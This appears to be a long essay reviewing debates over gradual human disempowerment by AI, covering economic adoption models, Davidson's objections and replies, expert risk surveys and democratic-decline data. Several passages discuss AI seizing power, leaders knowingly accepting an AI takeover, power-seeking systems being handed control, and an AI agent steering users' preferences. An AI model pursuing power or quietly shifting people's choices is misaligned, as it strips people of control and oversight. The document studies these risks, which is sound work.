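In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman extend this kind of reasoning to a whole economy over many years. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time and damages every sector that uses the new technology. Some of these sectors can't switch back to the old technology.

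Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with the quality of the technology. For example, an AI system that writes better can also write more convincing disinformation. They also assume that each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the numerical example of their 2023 working paper, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

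A planner who wants the best outcome for society compares what a sector gains now with what it might lose. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, it should adopt the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is how much more the new technology, of quality Q_N, produces than the old one, of quality Q_O. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the total value of what a sector that couldn't switch back would lose, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. In the bracket, δ is the damage per unit of the new technology's quality, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures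 how much less people value the future than the present.

Adoption should be gradual because the gain from switching grows as the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, while years without a disaster lower the probability of one. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first, and the most dangerous ones last. If all sectors switched at once and a disaster followed, many would be unable to switch back.

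In the model, a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. The damage it can do grows faster too, so a sector that cannot stop using it loses more. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of that value.

In the working paper's example, the old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and a sector has a 50% chance of being trapped. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but reaches only about 30% of sectors by year 40, compared with 78% for the slower-growing one.

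These figures call for a good deal of caution, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about them. They prove that the best level of adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. Much of the 20-year difference therefore comes from choosing a growth rate of 3.8%, which is very close to the 4% discount rate. They also assume that a disaster would do at least as much damage in every sector as the new technology produces there. If the damage were smaller in some sectors, faster growth could call for faster adoption. Both sets of numbers also imply that no sector should be using generative AI yet, four years after ChatGPT came out, so either the world has been very reckless or the numbers are wrong.

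The model's conclusions about private firms depend less on exact numbers. Firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if it is disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, with the highest rates where switching back is hardest and where firms bear the least of the damage. Regulators may not know enough to set such taxes, so Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, which is a much narrower restriction than slowing AI down everywhere.

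The model fits a sudden disaster better than gradual erosion, though. Twenty quiet years are good evidence against a disaster that would have been obvious, but weak evidence against a slow loss of skill or political influence, because those years would look quiet either way. A government that followed the model would become more confident and speed up adoption, possibly just as the damage was becoming hard to undo. A lack of reported problems is evidence against erosion only if somebody regularly checks whether caseworkers can still do the job and whether citizens can still get a decision overturned.

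### When people can learn only by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's harms over time, regardless of how much they use AI. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks this is often wrong. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls their assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes people more likely to discover a harm.

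Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a medical AI system misreads scans. Gans argues that AI's effects on schools are much harder to discover this way because they depend on how people respond. Students might lose motivation when a chatbot can do their homework, or they might benefit from using it as a personal tutor. A social media algorithm could also look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's article for the journal, concludes that a pause is useful only if people can learn about the harms during it.

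His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but also does damage of 40 in each if AI is harmful. A planner who cannot learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Suppose instead that full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and that the planner can then withdraw it. Ignoring discounting, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 40%. At 35%, the first period brings an expected loss of 4, but there is a 65% chance of discovering that AI is safe and gaining 10 in the second, so the expected net gain is 2.5. Even someone who expects AI to do more harm than good might therefore rationally adopt it to learn whether it is harmful.

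If adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on how worried the planner was to begin with. At a 20% probability of harm, a planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt fully, while one who could learn by doing should adopt at only about two thirds of full scale. At 28%, a planner who couldn't learn would stay out, but one who could learn should adopt at about 43% of full scale, because the information is worth some risk of permanent damage. (These figures come from the payoff equations in Gans's January 2024 draft, which misprints some of the solutions.)

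Gans is right that no laboratory can reproduce a labour market or an electorate. But his case for speed is strongest when adoption can be reversed, and people who worry that the window for acting is narrow deny that it can. He also assumes in his model that wider use always makes a harm easier to detect, but it could make gradual erosion harder to detect. If half of a country's benefits offices use AI, researchers can compare their caseworkers with those in the other half. Once every office uses it, researchers have no comparison group, and people may come to see the new level of skill as normal.

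A limited release can sometimes provide the information a regulator needs without full adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether an AI system is safe enough for immediate release or needs a trial with a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or have it withdrawn. Guerreiro et al. prefer this rule to a tax on harm because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else, and the regulator can't observe what developers believe.

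They point out that people used to find it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected users under the name Project Glasswing. Such a trial can reveal dangers that show up with few users, and a similar trial in a few offices could show whether caseworkers lose their skills. But neither trial could show what happens to tax revenue or elections when a whole country depends on AI. Guerreiro and his co-authors partly allow for this, since in their model short-run effects are an imperfect guide to long-run ones.

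Gans would also rely on legal liability. In his paper on the direction of innovation, he finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because firms that expect to pay take possible harms into account from the start. Liability could work well when a hospital's AI system misses a tumour and the patient sues. It is less promising for gradual erosion, where thousands of firms each contribute a little and a citizen whose vote has lost some of its influence can't identify the company responsible.

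### Dealing with problems as they appear

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, gives a different reason for waiting. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he compares gradual disempowerment with two faster dangers: an AI system seizing power and a small group of people using AI to stage a coup. He argues that preparing for these two is urgent because by the time either is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will fight back.

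Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, would unfold slowly. Once it had begun, people would understand it much better and could respond more effectively than they can today. They could also use powerful AI to help, as long as it wasn't working against them. Davidson expects millions of AI systems to spend years working on how to make AI serve people's interests while the process is still under way. In the extreme case where everyone was losing power, everyone would have a very strong reason to stop it. He concludes that these points suggest putting off work on gradual disempowerment.

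This is mainly an argument about priorities. Someone with one year of research to spend may well do more good by working on coups. That doesn't mean a government should wait to protect caseworkers' skills, which costs little and takes nothing away from research on coups. Davidson also has doubts about whether gradual disempowerment would happen at all, but his case for deferral holds even if the danger is real, provided people will be at least as able to respond later as they are now.

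Kulveit and colleagues deny that, since they expect people to find it harder to organise as companies and states gain influence over them. A co-author of the paper replied to Davidson that he had largely ignored how losses in one area reinforce losses in another. Davidson answered that the same connections could work in people's favour. If people start out with money, votes and cultural influence, each might help them keep the others. This is a fair point that the paper doesn't fully answer, because feedback loops can stabilise a society or destabilise it, depending on how strong the initial disturbance is.

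Another commenter gave a simpler reason why people could become less able to respond. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will probably manage, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Similarly, a population that lives entirely on state payments is much less likely than one that still earns wages to survive a bad policy long enough to reverse it.

Davidson also helped his critics' case by describing how people might fail to respond. In his scenario, people who profit from handing control to AI adopt beliefs that justify it, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. AI companies do less research into what people are losing, because the results make them look bad, and they stop offering truthful AI on some topics. Rival governments can't verify one another's promises, so none of them slows down. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected,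 but still unlikely. He doubts that culture would change so radically, since such changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer.

The scenario removes the help his own argument relies on. If people can't get honest answers from AI about how much influence they have lost, more powerful AI won't improve their response. Whether they can get honest answers depends partly on policy today. Requirements for independent testing, for instance, are probably easier to enact before the companies that object to them become much richer.

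Commenters also debated whether people would notice they were losing power. One defender of the paper cited the British monarchy, where the state still collects taxes in the king's name but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that kings did notice. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to him. If that is the better reading, the comparison undermines the idea that power slips away unnoticed, but it isn't much comfort, because Charles noticed in time to fight a war and still lost.

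The case for waiting is also stronger if nobody knows what to do. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks gradual disempowerment could be very important, but says it is unclear what anyone could do about it. That is a good reason not to rush into expensive measures, but also a reason to start research now, since people who wait until the problem is obvious will still need time to find out what works.

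### How long is the window?

Most people who say the window for action is closing don't say when it will close. CBS News reported in October 2026 that researchers say the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* at least gives a reason to hurry, because regulation takes years and AI changes rapidly. That difference in speed shows that governments are likely to act late, but it doesn't show how long they can wait before it is too late.

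The most common figure is five to ten years. Elon News Network says the Elon report as a whole treats the next five to ten years as critical, but in the researchers' press release only Salman Khatani, a futurist in Karachi, gives that range. His reason is that AI's role will afterwards be "too entrenched to reshape", which restates the idea of a window without explaining its length. Hunter-Torricke, in his personal newsletter *Another Future is Possible*, believes there are "roughly ten years left" to rethink basic assumptions, because inequality, weakening democracy, geopolitical conflict and climate change make one another worse and AI will amplify them all. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be ten years rather than five or twenty.

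*Borrowed Time* (Perry, 2025) gives the most precise date for when the window to act closes, January 2028, but that date is also the least convincing. It relies on forecasts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive in less than 30 months. Even if those forecasts are right, they cover only when the technology will exist, not when a tax office will lose its last experienced inspector or when a parliament will no longer be able to change the law. Those events could come years after superintelligence or, in some offices, before it.

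A better estimate would start with a particular institution. Suppose a benefits office automates its work, hires no new caseworkers and loses 15% of its experienced ones each year. To return to human casework, it would need at least a third of its original experienced staff to train replacements. It falls below that level during the seventh year. If a new rule takes three years to pass and put into practice, somebody has to notice the problem and start work by the fourth year, when more than half of the experienced staff are still there and the office appears to be running well. If the office loses only 5% a year, it takes about 21 years to reach that level.

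Institutions would therefore differ greatly in how long they have to act, and some could extend that time at little cost by continuing to train a few people. None of the published figures is based on such a calculation, although many offices already keep the staff records it would need.

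## The case that the danger is overstated

The length of the window matters only if people would otherwise lose their influence, which some readers of the argument doubt. Tom Davidson, who thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, also questions the hypothesis itself. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

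### Owners, customers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence as wages disappear. Davidson's first objection is that people also own the companies, land and data centres. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson expects them to save very little, because anyone can run more copies of a program and competition among the copies would push their pay down towards their running costs. If they got rich anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50%.

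Suppose a country has an income of 100 billion a year, 60 billion from wages and 40 billion from capital. The poorer half of households gets 15 billion of the wages and 1 billion of the capital income, or 16 billion in all. AI then triples the country's income to 300 billion, and all of it goes to owners of capital, divided among them in the same proportions as before. The poorer half now gets 7.5 billion, less than half of what it had, yet humans as a group have lost nothing. The country could easily afford to bring the poorer half back to 16 billion with a tax of about 3% on the richer half's income, but whether it would do so depends on politics.

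Davidson accepts that ownership would become very concentrated. One of his remedies is to tax AI and use the revenue to give everyone a sum of money, which they would be legally required to invest and could spend only the yearly return from. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision each year.

Three of the paper's authors answered Davidson in the comments. Jan Kulveit replied that property and taxes rely on the state to enforce them, so people who live off investments depend on the state more than people who work. Davidson said that property already depends on the state completely. David Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. But another commenter noted that the same rules would also keep most AI systems from investing. Davidson concluded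 that the rules would concentrate wealth among people who can legally invest, which he had already predicted.

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sells. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit thinks this is backwards, because culture shapes what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but influence right-wing political discussion in the US. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce the culture. That helps only if the owners want something other than clicks, and Duvenaud expects many of them to be shareholders in companies that compete for clicks. The correction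 Davidson expects also depends on people seeing the harm. They may see it in someone who can't put their phone down, but a person can stop forming their own opinions and still look successful.

The commenter who had brought up the execution of Charles I granted that persuasion also helped to take power from kings. The best writers were mostly commoners, the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, and some aristocrats sincerely came to believe that they should have less power. If AI systems write the most engaging books and argue for giving more power to AI, people might be persuaded in the same way. But the court put up with Voltaire because wit was scarce, and AI would make it plentiful. The commenter thought that if people who favoured human control paid for 1% of the content, it could be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and readers could choose what they preferred. Someone else argued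 that medieval kings had survived because quarrelling lords needed someone to settle their disputes, and that the justification for kings vanished once they began to rule in earnest. That is quite close to the paper's mechanism, in which people lose their protection when they stop being useful to the powerful.

Davidson's hardest question is how the leaders of the US, China and a few AI companies would lose power. There aren't many of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading. Kulveit doesn't think a few dozen people control a state, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation. If officials align the government's AI with the state as a whole, he expects leaders to end up rubber-stamping the AI's work. If they align it with the president, he thinks the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which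 citizens and much of the state would resist. Davidson asks why the leaders wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the AI's goals.

David Krueger thinks leaders might see an AI takeover coming and accept it. A leader could settle for a century of wealth and power before the AI takes over, and each leader who takes such a deal puts pressure on the others to do the same. Duvenaud added that leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them, so having access to good advice may not change much.

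Part of this disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. Kulveit says his argument holds even if AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment in that case. Krueger expects that safe systems will perform worse than unsafe ones, and that competition will therefore stop people from using the safe ones even after researchers have worked out how to build them. Krueger could say this outcome happened even though alignment had been solved, while Davidson could still call it misalignment.

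Davidson's argument about the most powerful people is stronger than the replies to it, because none of the replies shows step by step how the last few people in power would lose control. This matters a lot for the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but much less for a voter or a caseworker, who loses the same influence whether it goes to an AI system or to a few billionaires.

### Would people fight back?

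Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he points out that every feedback loop in their accounts makes things worse. None involves growing harm provoking a response that reduces it. He thinks they treat society as passive, although people have repeatedly organised resistance during periods of disruptive technological change.

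People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks a widely believed warning about AI could have the opposite effect, by provoking enough resistance to prevent what it predicts. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development, which could happen before such AI exists.

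Jedlička's historical examples are only mildly encouraging. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. He thinks today's workers may be better placed to organise, since many of those affected are highly skilled professionals, and he cites the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023.

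But a strike by screenwriters hurts a studio only as long as the studio needs screenwriters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes this kind of leverage. If they are right, resistance loses power as companies replace people, so it is weakest when the losses are easiest to see. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or even settle a society's path permanently. He also thinks the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

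Jedlička makes a stronger point about geography. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss, but the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's ruling party keeps tight control of companies, and the US mostly leaves companies alone. These places may well end up with different arrangements. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold AI back lose out to countries that don't, so a protected workforce might not stay protected. Jedlička doesn't show that the differences between countries would survive this competition.

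A backlash could draw on existing public unease. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2025 poll, most US adults expected AI to harm key human capacities. Jedlička also lists early acts of resistance, including hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, though he grants that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

It is much less clear that such opinions become policy. Someone who worries about AI may still vote on the price of food, and a government can't infer from a general worry what to restrict. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides of the AI debate support. They blame veto points and procedures that have accumulated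 over decades.

Officials find it easier to act when they can point to a victim. Jedlička mentions publicly documented cases of delusions and suicidality associated with intensive use of AI. Families can take such cases to a court or a newspaper, but a caseworker who slowly forgets how to check a claim has no comparable harm to report. A backlash is therefore a better protection against the series of disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes, which hurt people visibly, than against a loss of influence that many people find convenient.

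### Slow institutions and strong governments

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that new AI capabilities take a long time to affect the economy, because somebody has to build a product, companies have to reorganise work around it, and regulators have to allow it. They therefore thought that a rapid collapse in white-collar employment was unlikely and that society would have time to adapt.

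AI's capabilities have advanced quickly since then. But a hospital that wanted to use an AI system for diagnosis would still have to connect it to patient records, work out who is liable for its mistakes and retrain the staff, however good the system was.

The broad economic figures support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they answered in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, accepts their view of the labour market. He points out that economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

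But figures like these could miss the loss that matters here. An office that stops hiring caseworkers can lose its human expertise without firing anyone, and the unemployment rate won't show it as long as other employers are recruiting.

These limits on the speed of adoption do not apply to everyone. A person can ask a chatbot to write a condolence letter without going through a procurement process. Slow adoption by institutions may therefore protect a tax office for a decade without protecting its employees' judgement or friendships.

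Even for institutions, slow change only partly answers the concern. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis already assumes a slow process, and if that process takes forty years instead of ten, the outcome is the same unless people use the extra thirty years to prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about liberty responds to a different worry. Thompson argues that AI's dangers in areas such as hacking and biology justify extraordinary government action. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

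Some who argue that the danger is overstated give examples of governments overreaching. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions on encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

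Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls meant to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands to become increasingly strict. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the basic techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. A government that wanted to keep control would have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download, and perhaps decide what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, for instance by helping hospitals and power grid operators find and fix security flaws.

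They think such control has already begun, citing the US government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk and rumours about licensing requirements. Anyone who fears concentrated power should be uneasy about a government that could decide, without a new law, which AI people may use.

However, this objection is weak against the least burdensome measures to prevent erosion. For example, a legislature could require benefits offices to keep some caseworkers processing claims by hand. The rule would be precautionary, but it would burden the offices that are creating the dependence, and it would pass through the ordinary legislative process. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it resilience. A ban on replacing workers with AI would be much harder to defend by their standards. They also admit that governments have been bad at building resilience, and the erosion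 that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make governments worse at it.

### When delegation gives people more control

Davidson thinks it is a mistake to count every decision that passes from a person to an AI system as a loss, as people who worry about erosion usually do. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their goals might achieve them far better. He says that leaving big decisions to people in such a world would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old, and that not handing over control could be a grave mistake.

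He is plainly right that delegation can help in everyday cases. For the woman whose bank refused her a loan because of a score nobody could explain, an AI assistant might find the rule that entitles her to a human review, draft the request and spot the error in her credit file. She would do less of the work herself but have more agency, because her judgement that the refusal was unfair would now have some effect. Davidson suggests that many problems of political oversight could be solved if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

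This delegation is safe because she can dismiss the assistant. Someone who hires a lawyer gains control over their case, while an adult under legal guardianship loses control, even if the guardian is kinder and cleverer than the lawyer. Davidson's comparison with a child has the same weakness. Parents decide for a ten-year-old on the understanding that the child will take over in a few years, but Davidson doesn't describe any point at which people would take control back from AI.

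Delegation can also change what people want without their noticing. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the data analysts were still formally in charge but mostly went along with their AI agent's preferences. If an assistant can shift its user's choices that far, the user's satisfaction with the outcome is weak evidence that the assistant served them.

In the discussion of his notes, Davidson conceded that people should plausibly demand more of an AI system than not seeking power before they hand it control. Krueger worried that people might not demand even that, and might knowingly build power-seeking systems and hand them control when they could have built safer ones.

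Much of what the state does lies between a single task and government as a whole, which makes it harder to tell whether delegating that work to AI also hands over power. An AI system that decides every benefit claim for ten years, in an office where nobody can check the results, is much closer to governing than one that decides a single claim, even if no one ever decided to hand over power.

### What 272 experts thought

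Experts who study AI risk have tried to compare these dangers with more sudden ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to assess 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were.

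One of the 24 was "loss of human agency and autonomy". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, which might leave people disempowered or mentally enfeebled. Almost half of the panel, 127 experts, said they had relevant knowledge of it. It wasn't among the five risks rated most severe, which averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Assuming companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but gave only five a chance above 10%. Loss of agency wasn't one of those five, so the panel put its chance between 5% and 10%.

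Even 5% within five years would be alarming if accurate. But Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. The experts also had different harms in mind when they rated loss of agency. One cited suicides among people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, while another cited gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values.

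The panel was more worried about power centralization, the study's name for power concentration. It ranked fourth by severity, with an 18% chance of catastrophe, or 11% with precautions, and 23.5% of the experts named it among their top three concerns. That fits Davidson's view that a few people winning is a more plausible danger than everyone losing.

Overreliance, which covers people trusting or depending on AI too much, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Both questions covered the same five years, so the short horizon can't explain the difference. Ranks can exaggerate small gaps, since only 0.05 points separated the five most severe risks, but a difference of twelve places is still large.

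One explanation is that the severity scale doesn't capture this kind of harm well. It covers ten areas, including deaths, money, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but not skill, judgement or friendship. One expert, rating the severity of overreliance, mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs containing material fabricated by AI, and estimated that this could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. Another, explaining a choice of top concerns, described overreliance as a silent erosion of judgement that becomes extremely difficult to reverse. That harm is hard to convert into dollars or deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the scale's thresholds for security threats than for gradual social change.

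The other explanation, which favours the sceptics, is that overreliance may seem worse to people who know less about it. Only experts who claimed relevant knowledge rated a risk's severity, whereas everyone could name any risk as a top concern. The study's data are public, so researchers could check whether the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance named it as a top concern less often than the rest of the panel. If so, the people who know most about overreliance worry least about it. If not, the severity scale is probably at fault.

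## The case that the erosion is already underway

Some critics think it is a mistake to discuss the erosion as a forecast, because it has already begun. One objection is that human agency and democracy were declining long before modern AI, so AI can at most speed up the decline. Another is that AI and the simpler algorithms before it are already doing the damage, so talk of a window that closes in ten years distracts from the people they are harming now. These objections need different evidence and lead to different policies, because only the second treats AI as a major cause.

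### When democracy began to decline

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate elections, civil liberties and checks on government in their countries, and combines the ratings into an index from 0 to 1. The year in which democracy began to decline depends on how one averages the countries' scores, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

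| How countries count | Peak | Fall by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% |
| By economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% |

The average level of democracy, weighted by population, has fallen back to where it was in 1978. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, dates the start of the decline to 2006. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. Only 21% of people live in countries it rates Free, down from 46% two decades ago. India accounts for most of that drop, because Freedom House moved it from Free to Partly Free in 2021 and more than a sixth of the world's people live there.

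ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it can't have started any of these declines. Social media could have started only some of them. Facebook launched in 2004, after the measures weighted by population and by output had peaked, but the simple country average peaked when social media was already widespread. Freedom House blames coups, armed conflict, repression and elected leaders who attack democratic institutions, all of which can happen without social media or AI.

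The decline is also uneven. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free throughout. But the freedoms that declined most matter a good deal for agency, because people use them to find out about a bad decision and fight it. In Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026), the average score for personal expression is down 17%, and the scores for media freedom and due process are each down 15%.

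Some political scientists doubt that there has been a recent global decline in democracy. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that don't depend on experts' judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a decline over the previous decade. Perhaps expert ratings have fallen because experts read gloomy news about the world and rate their own countries lower.

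Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how experts rate their own country. They asked roughly half of a group of 334 V-Dem experts about democracy worldwide before asking about their own country, and the others afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means a steeper decline, those asked about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same prompt did lower their ratings of their country's restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global pessimism out of their judgments on the subject they know. That is reassuring, but one survey question is a much weaker influence than ten years of bad news, and the experiment can't rule out a modest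 bias.

Election results are also an incomplete measure of democracy, because a government can weaken its critics without tampering with the vote count. Nord and colleagues find that in the United States, the score for the legislature's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections stayed stable.

### Whose preferences US policy follows

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page argued in 2014 that the United States held elections but largely ignored most of its voters. Gilens had collected polls on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002. He estimated how many people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income supported each proposal, and checked whether it took effect within four years. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence" after accounting for the preferences of affluent people and organised interest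 groups. If they were right, most Americans already had little collective agency for AI to erode.

Critics soon pointed out that the affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reanalysed the data. According to Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016), it found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 policies, or 90%. On the 185 where they split, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle class. Gilens answers this kind of criticism in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, arguing that people can get the policies they want without having influenced them.

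To find out who influenced policy, Gilens looked only at policies on which support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step produced the famous result through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes in the combined data. The invented numbers below show how this works, with each row standing for the same number of policies.

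| Who likes the policies more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The affluent | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| The poor | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 60% | 35% |

Within the top two rows, and again within the bottom two, adoption is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But a line fitted through all four rows is flat for the poor, while for the affluent it still rises 10 points for every 20 points of support. A researcher who combined the rows would report that policy follows the affluent and ignores the poor.

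The table doesn't prove that the poor have influence either. A government that listened only to the affluent could produce nearly the same numbers, because within each half of the table the two groups' support rises together. When Enns ran simulations based on the real data and made policy follow only the affluent, the corrected method still detected an apparent response to the poor. He concludes that these data can't show which income group policy responds to. They do show that policy tracks the public as a whole, about as strongly as it tracks business groups.

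We can't learn much from this about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that political influence must rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top. Enns agreed but said a study of the 90th percentile couldn't show it.

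A more basic limitation is that the study combines two decades of policies into one estimate, so it can't show whether ordinary people were losing influence. Even if Gilens and Page were entirely right that ordinary people had little influence, their result would instead weaken Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that today's institutions serve people fairly well. Enns's criticism makes that assumption somewhat safer.

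### Were organisations there first?

People raised an older version of the objection against large organisations. Max Weber, the German sociologist, argued early in the twentieth century that bureaucracy is efficient because officials apply general rules and set aside their personal feelings. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how shareholders in large American companies had lost control to managers. People who dispute an insurer's decision often find that nobody seems to have made it. On this view, AI continues a long process in which organisations pursue their own targets, and people benefit only while those targets happen to suit their interests.

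Kulveit and colleagues reply that these organisations still needed people to run them. A ministry could do only what its staff could think of and were willing to carry out, and AI would remove that limit.

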